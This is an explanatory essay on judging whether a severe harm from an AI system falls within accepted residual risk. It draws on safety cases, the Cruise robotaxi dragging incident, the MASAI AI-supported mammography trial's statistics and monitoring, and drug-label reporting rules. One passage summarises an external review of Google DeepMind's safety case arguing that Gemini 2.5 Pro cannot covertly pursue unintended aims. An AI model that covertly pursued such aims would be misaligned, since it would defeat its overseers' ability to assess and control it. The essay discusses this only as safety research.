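# When a severe harm from an AI system falls within accepted residual risk

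## What it means for a harm to fall within accepted risk

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and oil platforms have written safety cases for decades, and developers of AI systems have recently begun to do the same. A safety case rarely guarantees that nobody will be harmed. Some risk, called residual risk, remains after all the planned safeguards are in place, and the people responsible for the system accept that risk when they put the system into use. If someone later dies or is seriously injured, the people responsible have to work out whether the harm falls within the risk they accepted or is evidence against the safety case.

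A crash in San Francisco on October 2, 2023 illustrates the problem. A human-driven car struck a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that Exponent, an engineering firm Cruise hired to find the technical cause, concluded that the robotaxi could not have predicted the accident. The other car was one car length ahead, in the next lane. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that Exponent also found that the robotaxi had correctly detected and tracked both the woman and the other car. But the software then failed to detect where the woman was, registered the impact on the wrong part of the car and had the car's own position wrong, Fox Business reported. As a result,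 the car drove on instead of making an emergency stop and dragged her 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

How severe a harm was is a separate question from whether it shows that a claim in the safety argument is false. The injuries show the severity, but answering the second question requires comparing the event with a specific claim. Suppose, for illustration, that the safety case for such a taxi claims that the car brakes in time for pedestrians whose movements it could foresee, and that after a collision it locates the person it has hit and stops. The impact barely changes the support for the braking claim. The dragging contradicts the stopping claim, and would have done so even if the woman had got up with a few bruises. Severity depends a good deal on luck, such as where a body lands and how soon an ambulance comes, so a death can be consistent with every claim in the safety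 case, and a near miss that hurts nobody can still show that one is false.

"Severe" here means death or grave injury, even to one person. Some writers on AI use the word differently. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), by six outside reviewers, quotes Google DeepMind researchers who reserve "severe harm" for incidents that "significantly harm humanity". The researchers exclude a self-driving car crash because human drivers regularly cause fatal crashes. That usage confuses how severe a harm is with whether its risk is accepted, since it excludes a death because similar deaths are common, however bad it was for the person who died.

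### A small safety argument and its terms

British nuclear operators adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, as part of a shift to regulation in which the regulator set goals and the operator showed how it met them. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) recounts this history and gives a small example. A satellite carries a neural network that looks for wildfires in the satellite's images and sends alerts to the ground. The hazards are that emergency services may miss a fire or send crews to one that does not exist. Two of the safety requirements are laid out below as a miniature safety case.

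| Part of the argument | Statement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | The alert service is acceptably safe for warning emergency services of wildfires in its area | The two supporting claims |
| Supporting claim on missed fires | The service identifies 95% of the active wildfires that the satellite's instrument captures | Results on test images in which experts have marked every fire |
| Supporting claim on false alerts | False alerts are no more frequent than those of the existing service, which average 52 a month | A trial of the new service alongside the old one |

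The figures come from Habli and colleagues; the top claim's wording and the evidence are illustrations.

The 95% figure implies an accepted rate of one missed fire in 20. An accepted rate is the frequency of a named harm that somebody wrote down and judged tolerable before the harm occurred. If the satellite captures images of 400 fires in a season, the designers have accepted about 20 misses. The 400 fires are the exposure, the amount of use against which we count failures. One of the missed fires may reach a farmhouse and kill two people, and the claim that the system misses about one fire in 20 will still be true.

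*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity, so the residual risk depends on how often a missed fire kills someone as well as on the miss rate. An acceptance criterion is the rule by which a given residual risk counts as tolerable. The claim about false alerts includes its criterion, which is that the system must be no worse than the present service. Robotaxi developers often use a similar rule, positive risk balance, which requires a system to cause less harm overall than what it replaces. British safety regulation relies on another rule, that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which allows an operator to stop reducing a risk once the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the gain. The 95% figure doesn't show which rule produced it. Habli and colleagues leave the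 justification for the figure, including why it is 95% and not 98%, to a separate argument.

Whether a harm falls within accepted risk depends on how the claim is worded. The 95% covers only fires that the instrument captures, so a fire that starts where the satellite is not looking is not one of the accepted misses. Habli and colleagues also list a requirement that the service warn emergency services within three hours of a fire's start. A fire that the network finds after five hours meets the 95% claim but violates this requirement. If someone dies as a result, the death should be judged against the three-hour requirement, not counted among the expected missed fires.

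### Indicators that show when a claim is false

Engineers can learn that a safety claim has failed before anyone dies. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires developers to define safety performance indicators. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) explains these in detail. An indicator is a measurement taken during operation, with a threshold and a link to one claim in the safety case. For the satellite, it might be the share of captured fires that the network missed over a season, with a threshold of 5%. If the share exceeds 5%, the claim is false.

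Ratiu and colleagues stress that a claim can be false even while its indicator stays within bounds, because an indicator catches only some of the ways the claim can fail. In the satellite example, a missed fire is counted only if someone learns of it by another route, so a fire that burns out unseen in a remote forest never enters the figures.

UL 4600 distinguishes lagging indicators, which count events such as collisions after they happen, from leading indicators, which give earlier warning. A rise in unexpected activations of a fail-safe is a leading indicator. The standard does not let a developer rely on lagging indicators alone. A severe harm is a very late signal, and ideally another indicator will have changed before it occurs.

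### Investigating, patching and reopening

After a severe harm, people tend to ask whether the developer "responded", which can mean at least three things. Investigating the event means reconstructing what happened and why. Patching means making a change that addresses one failure without re-examining the safety argument. Reopening the argument means checking whether its claims, assumptions and evidence still hold.

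An investigation of the farmhouse fire would recover the satellite image and establish why the network found nothing in it. If thin cloud hid the flames, a patch might retrain the network on cloudy images or make it raise an alert on weaker signs of fire. Reopening would mean asking whether the test images contained as much cloud as the region has, whether the service still finds 95% of fires, and whether 95% was good enough to begin with.

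Each can happen without the others, though a patch affects more than it seems to. A network that raises alerts on weaker signs will find more fires but also send more crews to false alarms. The claim about false alerts may then no longer hold, because the trial that supported it was run on the old network. According to Ratiu and colleagues, UL 4600 requires developers who update the software to consider whether the indicators need updating too.

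Every severe harm is worth investigating, even if most of them leave the argument intact, because nobody can know that a harm falls within the accepted rate without finding out what kind of harm it was. After the San Francisco crash, for example, an official who knew only of the impact could reasonably have recorded it as a collision that another driver caused. But the car had also pulled forward and dragged the woman. The California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, 2023. Cruise later reported that part of the department's stated reason was that the company had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting on the morning after the crash.

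Koopman (2024) describes the external report that Cruise commissioned. A law firm wrote 109 pages, mostly on regulatory compliance and who knew what, and Exponent wrote 86 pages of technical root-cause analysis. By that description, both parts are investigations of one event, and whether the safety argument for the whole fleet still held is a separate question.

### Proposals for arguments that change with field data

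Recent work on safety cases treats reopening a case as ordinary maintenance. Feakins and colleagues describe the safety case as a document that engineers maintain from the start of development until the system is retired. They criticize much of the work on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, for focusing mainly on the moment of release. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2025) assumes that incidents are inevitable once automated vehicles drive in open traffic, and it designs a life cycle for the safety argument in which field data are the main source of improvements.

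In Loba and colleagues' scheme, a violated indicator triggers a root-cause analysis, and the response depends on what the engineers find. Their example is an automated truck that is not designed for heavy snowfall, so it must detect snow and bring itself to a safe state. The indicator is the rate at which it fails to detect snow. When that rate crosses its threshold, the engineers may find that they based the threshold on a poor assumption, in which case they correct it and leave the structure of the argument unchanged. Loba and colleagues expect this to happen often in early commercial operation. The engineers may instead find that the truck is driving into conditions it cannot handle, in which case they restrict where it operates or change its sensors, and rewrite the claims to match. If the analysis reveals a gap in the template they used to build the argument, they revise the template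 too.

Correcting the threshold is the step open to abuse, because a company can raise a violated threshold and still have followed the procedure on paper. The root-cause analysis offers some protection, but a threshold is a weak test if its owner can change it alone, and Loba and colleagues leave roles and responsibilities to later work.

For general-purpose AI, the level of accepted risk may never have been quantified. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* examines Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the abilities it would need to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The reviewers found no quantitative summary of the risk left after safeguards and concluded that the residual risk of the deployment was unknown. Without a stated rate of harm, no one can determine whether a particular harm falls within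 it. This finding is less damning than it may sound, because the reviewers could not tell whether the safety case had informed the decision to deploy or was a research exercise. They ask for stated conditions under which a safety case stops being valid, a process that feeds operational data back into the risk assessment, and a set of events that trigger a reassessment, such as model updates, jumps in capability, changes in the scope of deployment and new threat intelligence. Incidents would enter the assessment as operational data rather than as triggers.

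*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) goes furthest towards automation. It proposes linking claims to live measurements and using software to build each version of a safety case, check it and store it where regulators can compare versions. One reason is that people discover after training, and sometimes after release, what a model can do. Another is that a firm that builds on another company's model may not be told when the model changes, and a failure rate measured on the old version may no longer describe the system in use.

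These are designs illustrated with small examples. Ratiu and colleagues call their work initial and list ways it could fail, including responding to a violated indicator too late to prevent losses. Habli and colleagues acknowledge critics who find no robust evidence that safety cases work as a method of regulation.

### Two starting positions and five questions

People who read the same safety case can still disagree about how to interpret a severe harm. On one view, a probabilistic claim already allows for some failures. The satellite's designers expected it to miss 20 fires a season, so treating each miss as a refutation would misread their claim as a promise of perfection. Reopening the argument after every miss would also take up time that engineers should spend watching the leading indicators. And it would penalise candour, because a developer who wrote down a failure rate would face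 demands for re-examination that a vaguer competitor might escape.

The strength of this argument depends on the rate. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to AI catastrophes, with an acceptable probability of, for example, 0.1% over a period of deployment. One catastrophe does not strictly contradict that figure, but it can be strong evidence against it. An evaluator who starts out 95% confident that the true probability is 0.1%, and 5% confident that it is 10%, should be about 84% confident in the higher figure after one catastrophe. If the evaluator is instead 95% confident that the satellite misses 5% of fires, and 5% confident that it misses 10%, a single missed fire raises confidence in the higher rate only to just under 10%. *Safety Cases* recommends that auditors monitor safety cases continuously and revoke certification if evidence invalidates them.

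On the opposing view, a severe harm always calls for another look at the risk, because it may have been wrongly accepted. The engineers may have measured the rate of harm on unrepresentative data, or the rate may be accurate but too high to tolerate. Koopman (2024), in slides for a talk, says that a good overall risk figure does not settle how the risk is distributed, whether the vehicle drives negligently, or whether it behaves in ways that would justify a recall. Similarly, a satellite service could find 95% of all fires and still miss most of those in one cloudy valley. Ratiu and colleagues propose a monitor for cases in which losses occur at the level of the whole system although no indicator lower in the argument has crossed its threshold. They treat such cases as a sign that the early warning is inadequate.

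If "a fresh look" means an investigation, the first camp has no reason to object, which resolves some of this disagreement. The remaining disagreement is over whether the claims themselves must also be re-examined when the investigation has found nothing wrong. Five questions help decide this. They are a way to order the cases that follow and don't come from any standard.

1. Was this kind of harm named in advance? The satellite's designers named missed fires. They did not name a late alert when they wrote the 95% claim.
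2. Is its frequency within the accepted rate? The answer needs a count of failures, a measure of exposure and usually a statistical test.
3. Did the safeguards behave as the argument described? A car that is supposed to stop after a collision, and drives on, fails here whatever the frequency.
4. Were the people and conditions those assumed? Evidence from clear skies supports little about cloudy ones.
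5. Was the acceptance itself justified, and by whom?

A bad answer to any of the first four questions is a reason to reopen the argument, even if the harm was slight. A bad answer to the fifth can reopen it even when the other answers are good, and the fifth is the hardest to answer from inside a company. Feakins and colleagues say regulators, users and developers all need to help decide how much residual risk to tolerate, though they also describe the usual practice, in which a single "risk owner" decides whether to accept a risk or spend more on reducing it. Habli and colleagues want the safety case to include a claim that the tolerable residual risk is distributed equitably among everyone affected, and would rule out arrangements in which some groups bear risk without benefit. When Cruise put its cars on the road with California's permission, the company and the state accepted a risk that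 fell partly on pedestrians like the woman in San Francisco.

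## Counting failures against an accepted rate in AI-supported cancer screening

Breast screening programmes already count the cancers they fail to find, so they are a good place to ask whether a harm's frequency is within an accepted rate. An interval cancer is a breast cancer that doctors diagnose after a woman gets the all-clear from a mammogram but before her next screening, or within two years if that screening was her last. Interval cancers generally have a worse prognosis than cancers found at screening. Kristina Lång, a radiologist at Lund University, explains in The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds* that researchers use the interval cancer rate as a substitute for deaths, which take much longer to count.

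Many interval cancers would occur even if radiologists made no errors. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists re-examine the mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. The radiologists found nothing abnormal in 69% of cases, and the other 31% were potentially missed. *A comparison of tumour characteristics of screen-detected and interval cancers* gives a lower share of missed cancers, 13% in one British group of patients and about 20% across the UK programme.

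### The MASAI trial and its margin

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram, but many countries are short of breast radiologists. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, which tested whether software could identify the mammograms that need a second reader. At four sites in southwest Sweden, a computer randomly assigned each woman to one of two groups after her mammogram. In the control group, two radiologists read the images without AI. In the AI group, a program called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists saw the scores, with suspicious areas marked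 when the score was 8 or more, and made the final decision on whether to call a woman back for tests.

Among the first 80,000 women, this arrangement reduced the number of readings by 44%. It also sent 92% of the AI group's examinations to a single reader, so the group could miss cancers that only a second radiologist would have caught. The researchers decided beforehand how much of this to tolerate. The success rule in the trial's registration, *Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)* (2021), allowed the AI group an interval cancer rate up to 20% higher than the control group's, citing the trade-off between interval cancers and workload. The registration first appeared on April 9, 2021, three days before the first woman entered the trial, and Lång and colleagues report that later versions of the protocol left the planned analyses unchanged.

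A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a set amount, called the margin. MASAI's margin set the accepted rate at 1.2 times the rate under double reading, and the researchers committed to it before they began counting.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The table also includes group sizes from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* and raw counts from Telegraph India's *AI-supported mammography more effective than standard screening*.

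| | AI-supported reading | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women (95% confidence interval) | 1.55 (1.23 to 1.92) | 1.76 (1.42 to 2.15) |
| Share of all cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of the two interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. A confidence interval shows how far chance could plausibly have moved the estimate. The AI group passed because the whole interval was below 1.2, as the trial required. But the interval also includes 1, so the trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers, although Telegraph India reported a 12% reduction as a finding.

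The trial also showed non-inferiority more narrowly than the headline figures suggest. The usual formula for such an interval reproduces the upper limit of 1.18 from these counts. By the same formula, one more interval cancer in the AI group would have left the limit just under 1.2, and two more would have put it over. The trial would then have failed to show non-inferiority, but it would not have shown that AI is worse, since the estimated ratio would still have been 0.90.

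### Why one missed cancer does not refute the trial

Suppose one of the 82 women dies, and a review finds that her tumour was visible, the software scored her mammogram 6, and the one radiologist who read it saw nothing wrong. The screening failed her, but her case, like the missed fire that reached the farmhouse, is already counted, as one of the 82 interval cancers. At the control group's rate, the margin would allow about 112 in a group of this size. Nobody can tell whether a second radiologist would have seen her tumour, because the control group still had 93 interval cancers with two radiologists reading each mammogram.

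An investigation might still find that the software had attached another woman's score to her images. The margin doesn't cover mixed-up scores, so her death would then fall outside it.

Someone could also accept all these figures but object to the 20%. The researchers chose it, and the Swedish Ethical Review Authority approved the study and waived written consent. Women learned of the trial from their invitations and could opt out, as 127 of the first 80,160 who came for screening did. A larger British trial, EDITH, has involved patients more directly in setting one of its limits. Its researchers consulted patient representatives before settling on a margin of two extra recalls per 1,000 women, according to its ISRCTN registration, *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025). The registration has no margin for interval cancers, a much more serious harm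 than recalls.

### Testing a count against chance

Once a health service adopts the software for everyone, it no longer has a control group, so it has to compare the number of interval cancers it finds with the number it expected. When these numbers are small, they vary a lot by chance.

A clinic that screens 2,600 women can expect about 4 interval cancers at the MASAI rate. If cancers occur independently and at a steady average rate, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of exactly k cancers as e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!, where λ is the expected number. For λ = 4, the probability is 1.8% for no cancers, 7.3% for one, 14.7% for two, and 19.5% each for three and four. These add up to about 63%, so the clinic has a 37% chance of five or more interval cancers even when the underlying rate has not changed. The chance of eight or more is 5%, and the chance of ten or more is 0.8%.

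Five interval cancers are therefore no reason to doubt the accepted rate, but ten are a good reason. If the rate is as claimed, a clinic chosen in advance has a 0.8% chance of recording ten or more. This is not the probability that the claim is true. Among 100 such clinics, the chance that at least one reaches ten by luck is 56%, so a count of ten at the worst clinic in the country does not by itself show a problem.

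A small clinic can also have a serious problem and pass the test. If its true rate doubled, it would expect eight interval cancers and have only a 28% chance of reaching ten. Larger numbers make the test more sensitive. Five cancers where four were expected and 125 where 100 were expected are both 25% excesses, but the second would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. MASAI was large for the same reason. Lång and colleagues calculated that they needed 100,000 women for at least an 80% chance of showing that the rate stayed within the margin.

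### When one event is enough

Comparing failures with an accepted rate works only when the harm happens often enough to count. One event can be strong evidence against a claim that a harm will almost never happen, as in the AI catastrophe example from Clymer and colleagues.

Imagine a hospital group with an argument that its screening software has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of assigning a whole day's risk scores to the wrong women. An evaluator has read the argument and is 95% confident that it is sound. If it is flawed, the evaluator thinks the yearly chance is 1 in 100. In the first year, it happens. There are two ways this could have come about:

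- The argument is sound and the hospital was very unlucky: 0.95 × 0.00001 = 0.0000095.
- The argument is flawed: 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005.

The probability that the argument is sound and the event happened by bad luck is 0.0000095, which is just under 2% of the event's total probability of 0.0005095. One event has therefore reduced the evaluator's confidence in the argument from 95% to about 2%. A year without the event would have raised that confidence by less than a tenth of a percentage point, and reaching 99% would take more than 160 such years.

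The reasoning comes from Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, who were writing about global catastrophes. They point out that a calculated risk is only the risk given that the calculation is right. The full probability of an event X, where A means that the argument is sound, is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

In the hospital's case, before anything has gone wrong, this comes to about 1 in 2,000, roughly fifty times the figure in the argument. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues add that the correction matters mainly when the claimed probability is very low.

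The 2% assumes that the evaluator considered only two hypotheses, each with an exact rate, and chose them before the event. It also assumes that the event is the one the argument was about and that the report of it is true. An evaluator who started with 99.9% confidence instead of 95% would end up at about 50%. If the starting confidence were still 95% but a flawed argument implied a chance of 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100, confidence would fall only to about 66%.

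A 5% chance of a flaw in a company's safety argument doesn't look pessimistic, although the evidence doesn't settle the exact number. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received the scrutiny that the top ones do. They treat this as a lower bound because many flawed arguments never lead to a retraction. They also find dose errors in about 1% to 2% of drug administrations in hospitals, where people are trying hard to get a simple calculation right. A company's safety argument has many more steps than a dose calculation, and so more chances for error.

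### What can spoil the comparison

Both calculations assume that the harms, the exposure and the system match those in the original claim, but any of them can differ without anyone noticing.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that local UK databases can have incomplete records of interval cancers. The researchers had to add known cases to their samples to bring each screening service up to its nationally reported rate. If a clinic has ten interval cancers but its database holds only five, the count looks normal against an expected four.

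The exposure can also be wrong. A woman screened last month has had almost no time to develop an interval cancer, so counting her as a full case makes a service's rate look too low. The length of follow-up also varies by country. Sweden screens women every 18 months to two years, while EDITH will count interval cancers over three years, so a British rate above 1.55 per 1,000 would not by itself mean that British screening was worse.

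An average can also hide a group of women for whom the system works badly. If 5% of women had 10 interval cancers per 1,000 and the rest had 1.1, the overall rate would still be 1.55. Women who have had breast surgery are a plausible example, because scars and the metal clips left by biopsies change the image. In *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*, which covers such women, the AI located the tumour in only 3 of 18 interval cancers. This sample is small and includes only cancers that screening had missed, so it can't show whether these women have a higher rate of interval cancers than others.

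A higher failure rate in one group doesn't necessarily breach a criterion that compares AI with double reading. In MASAI, screening with AI found 71% of cancers in women with extremely dense breasts, where tumours are hard to see, compared with 80.5% in all women, but double reading found only 60% in the same group (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026). MASAI's researchers did not collect data on race or ethnicity, so nobody can make the same comparison for ethnic groups in that trial, but EDITH's plan includes that comparison.

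The Poisson calculation also assumes that harms are independent, but harms from software errors often aren't. Suppose that interval cancers still averaged four a year but came in batches of five, because each faulty software setting affected many women before anyone corrected it. The chance of ten or more in a year would then be 19%, not 0.8%. A statistician who ignored the clustering would raise many false alarms about the overall rate. An investigator who looked only at the total could miss a faulty setting, because the five cancers it caused could be mistaken for chance. EDITH's researchers allocate whole clinic days to each type of reading, and their statistical models allow for similarities among women seen on the same day and at the same centre.

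MASAI used version 1.7 of the Transpara software. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, ran versions 1.7 and 2.1 on 117,709 old Norwegian examinations. Of the 737 cancers that radiologists had found at screening, version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5%, up from 87.1% with version 1.7. But 11 of the 737 lost their top score, and under MASAI's rules each would have gone from two readers to one. For three of the 11, both radiologists had originally recorded at least intermediate suspicion, so a single reader might well have caught them anyway.

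Among the 200 interval cancers in the same study, the share with the top score went from 45% to 44.5%, but 23 cancers had gained the top score and 24 had lost it. The share can therefore stay almost the same even when the system fails different women. Version 2.1 became available to clinics in December 2024, more than a year before Gommers and colleagues published the interval cancer results for version 1.7. Lång and colleagues plan to store the trial's mammograms so that researchers can run new versions on them. This would show how the scores change, but not how radiologists would respond to them.

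### Checking the count every month

A health service will test its figures repeatedly, rather than once after several years. If it tests each month's figures separately, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, it has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year when nothing is wrong. Testing the running total every month lowers that chance, because each total shares most of its data with the one before, but it is still above 5%.

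Vaccine safety researchers have dealt with this for years. The US Vaccine Safety Datalink, a surveillance network, developed the maximized sequential probability ratio test (MaxSPRT), which *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* describes. Before monitoring begins, statisticians choose the false-alarm risk they will tolerate over the whole period, how many times they will check the data, and how much data they expect at each check. They use these to calculate a critical value. At each check they compute a score, and they declare a signal if it exceeds the critical value.

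For Poisson counts, the score compares the number of events so far, c, with the number expected by then, μ. If c is no greater than μ, the score is zero. Otherwise it is c × ln(c/μ) − (c − μ), which measures how much better a raised rate fits the data than the expected rate. Five interval cancers against an expected four give a score of 0.12, ten give 3.16 and eleven give 4.13. If the critical value were 3.3, for example, ten cancers would fall just short of a signal, even though the probability of ten or more is only 0.8% in a single test. The threshold is stricter than for a single test because each repeated test adds another chance of a false signal.

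MaxSPRT has performed reasonably well on known problems. *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* describes a trial by Brown and colleagues on the records of about eight million insured Americans. The method detected the known risks of four out of five drugs and gave no signal for two negative-control drugs. Researchers in South Korea used it monthly for COVID-19 vaccines, and *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* explains that they ran further analyses whenever a signal appeared. A signal is a reason to examine the data further before drawing conclusions about the vaccine.

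The method's main weakness is the expected rate. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* notes that the Poisson version treats this rate as known without error, but the paper's proposed correction is for events that researchers count and later withdraw. A wrong baseline can do more damage by reversing the result. According to *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*, the Datalink team tested its early methods on an old whooping cough vaccine that was known to cause more seizures than its replacement, but the data seemed to show the opposite. Recorded seizure rates had changed over time, most likely because the sites had become better at collecting data. Breast screening has registries and a trial to supply a baseline, whereas robotaxi companies have to estimate one from human crash rates, and chatbot developers from suicides in the general population.

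### Field evidence that would reopen the argument

A screening service that adopts MASAI's method has to decide which rate to monitor against. The trial measured 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women, but its margin would allow about 2.1. If the service sets its alarm at 2.1, the rate could rise by a third without triggering it. Suppose a service with complete records has a steady rate of 2.0, which is within the accepted limit but above the top of the trial's confidence interval. The service should then reopen the argument to find out why the trial's result hasn't carried over. The women it screens may be older or at higher risk, in which case double reading would also have produced a higher rate there and the method may be fine. A rate clearly above 2.1, after the same check, would contradict the claim itself.

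Other evidence should reopen the argument regardless of the total, such as a group of women for whom AI-supported reading is clearly worse than double reading, or a cluster of missed cancers with one technical cause. Another warning sign would be a rise in the share of interval cancers that reviewers judge visible on the earlier mammogram, because it would suggest that radiologists were reading less carefully. Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists may come to rely too heavily on the software over time. Reviewers would need to apply the same rules each year, since the published shares depend heavily on how reviewers classify faintly visible tumours.

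Some changes call for re-examination before anyone is harmed, such as a new software version, different machines or less experienced radiologists. MASAI used one make of mammography machine, and 15 of its 16 radiologists had more than two years' experience in breast imaging. Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, pooled 14 studies of how well AI systems working alone rank mammograms with cancer above those without. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the average was 0.89, but the predicted range for a new setting was 0.73 to 0.96. They conclude that each programme needs its own validation before it starts.

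Because interval cancers take years to appear, a service also needs faster indicators. MASAI's researchers monitored the overall recall rate because a fall below the clinic's earlier average of 2.1% could have meant that radiologists were missing cancers. They could also have halted the trial if detection in the AI group had fallen to 3 cancers per 1,000 women, but the rate was 6.1. The share of examinations that receive the top score is also useful to track because it determines how many women get a second reader. Version 1.7 gave that score to 7% of examinations in the Swedish trial and 10% in the Norwegian data.

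EDITH's researchers plan to develop a method for monitoring these systems after a national rollout. NHS England announced in *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* that recruitment had begun in Cambridge, the first of 30 sites, and that nearly 700,000 women were due to take part over three years. The final analysis of interval cancers must wait for a second round of screening or more than three years of follow-up, and by then clinics will probably be using newer versions of the software.

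## Drug reactions already on the label

A drug's label, the official information for prescribers and patients, lists harms that doctors have seen in people taking the drug, including some that can kill. Drug safety rules formally distinguish kinds of harm that were named in advance from those that were not. A reaction is classified as expected if the label already describes its nature and severity, and in the United States that classification determines how quickly the manufacturer must report a death.

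A drug reaction counts as "expected" once someone has observed it and put it on the label, even if nobody has measured how often it happens or judged that frequency tolerable.

### What a company does with a reported death

Most of the definitions come from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and drug companies agree on common standards. Its guideline on drugs already on the market, E2D, dates from 2003. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) published the current revision, *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data*, in 2025.

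Suppose a man taking an arthritis drug dies of hepatitis, an inflammation of the liver, and his daughter phones the manufacturer. The company first checks that it has an identifiable patient, an identifiable person making the report, a suspect drug and a reaction. If the daughter says only that her father died, the company knows the outcome but not the reaction, and has to try to find out more. The day it has all four pieces of information is day zero.

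The company doesn't have to establish that the drug caused the death. Under the ICH guideline, the daughter's report implies a suspected link because she called unprompted. The US regulation, eCFR's *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*, covers any adverse event associated with a drug, "whether or not considered drug related". A company that files a report does not admit by doing so that its drug was to blame.

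The next test is whether the reaction is serious, meaning that it results in death, puts the patient at immediate risk of death, requires or prolongs a hospital stay, causes lasting disability or causes a birth defect. Doctors can also classify other events as serious if the patient needed treatment to prevent one of these outcomes. *Clinical Safety Data Management* (1995), the US Food and Drug Administration's version of an older ICH guideline on clinical trials, distinguishes seriousness from severity, which describes how intense a reaction is, so a severe headache may not be serious.

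The father's death is serious, so the company compares it with the label. The reaction is unexpected if the label doesn't list hepatitis. Under ICH's rule, the death is also unexpected if the label lists hepatitis but doesn't say it can be fatal. The table shows how the rules apply to three versions of the case.

| What the label lists | What happened to the patient | Expected? | US deadline | EU deadline |
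|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hepatitis, with no mention of deaths | Died of hepatitis | No | 15 days | 15 days |
| Hepatitis, with a statement that it can be fatal | Died of hepatitis | Yes | Next periodic report | 15 days |
| Hepatitis, with no mention of deaths | Survived the death of part of the liver (hepatic necrosis) | No | 15 days | 15 days |

The third case is unexpected because necrosis is more severe than hepatitis. The US regulation gives this same example. The regulation has no sentence about deaths, so the US answer in the first row depends on reading a fatal case as more severe than the label describes, or on following the ICH rule. FDA adopted the revised guideline in its *E2D(R1) Post-Approval Safety Data* (2026), but as guidance, which does not bind companies as a regulation does.

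The rule on deaths was already in ICH's *Post-Approval Safety Data Management* (2003), under which a reaction was also unexpected if any other outcome was inconsistent with the label. The revision dropped "outcome" from that general test but kept the rule on deaths. Much of the rest of the revision concerns newer sources of reports, such as social media and patient support programmes. The revision took effect in the EU on March 18, 2026, and EMA's *EU implementation strategy of ICH E2D(R1) Guideline* (2026) gave companies until September 18 to adapt.

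When a company cannot tell whether a reaction is expected, it has to treat it as unexpected. It also cannot assume that a reaction is expected just because the label mentions it for similar drugs. The classification can also change. If an autopsy shows that the father had hepatic necrosis, which the label doesn't mention, the company has to report his death within 15 days of receiving the result instead of waiting for the next periodic report.

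### Fifteen days or the next periodic report

In the United States, a company must report a serious unexpected reaction within 15 calendar days and promptly investigate it. Serious expected reactions go into periodic reports, which the company submits quarterly for three years after approval and yearly after that. Each report contains an analysis of the period's data, the individual case reports and a history of any action taken, such as a label change.

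This can greatly delay the manufacturer's report of a death to FDA. An annual report is due within 60 days of the end of the reporting year, so a labelled death that the company learns of on the first day of that year may not reach the agency for about 14 months. A doctor or relative might report the death to FDA directly before then. Labelled deaths abroad need not appear in these periodic reports.

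European law sets the reporting deadline by how serious a reaction is, regardless of whether it was expected. Under *Directive 2001/83/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001), companies must report every serious suspected reaction, inside or outside the EU, to a central database within 15 days. They have 90 days to report non-serious suspected reactions inside the EU. Most of a new EU medicines law applies only from December 2028, according to Europa Press's *La UE publica la reforma farmacéutica, que se aplicará en su mayoría*. The directive's rules continue until then, according to *EU Pharma Package* (2026) by the law firm Arthur Cox.

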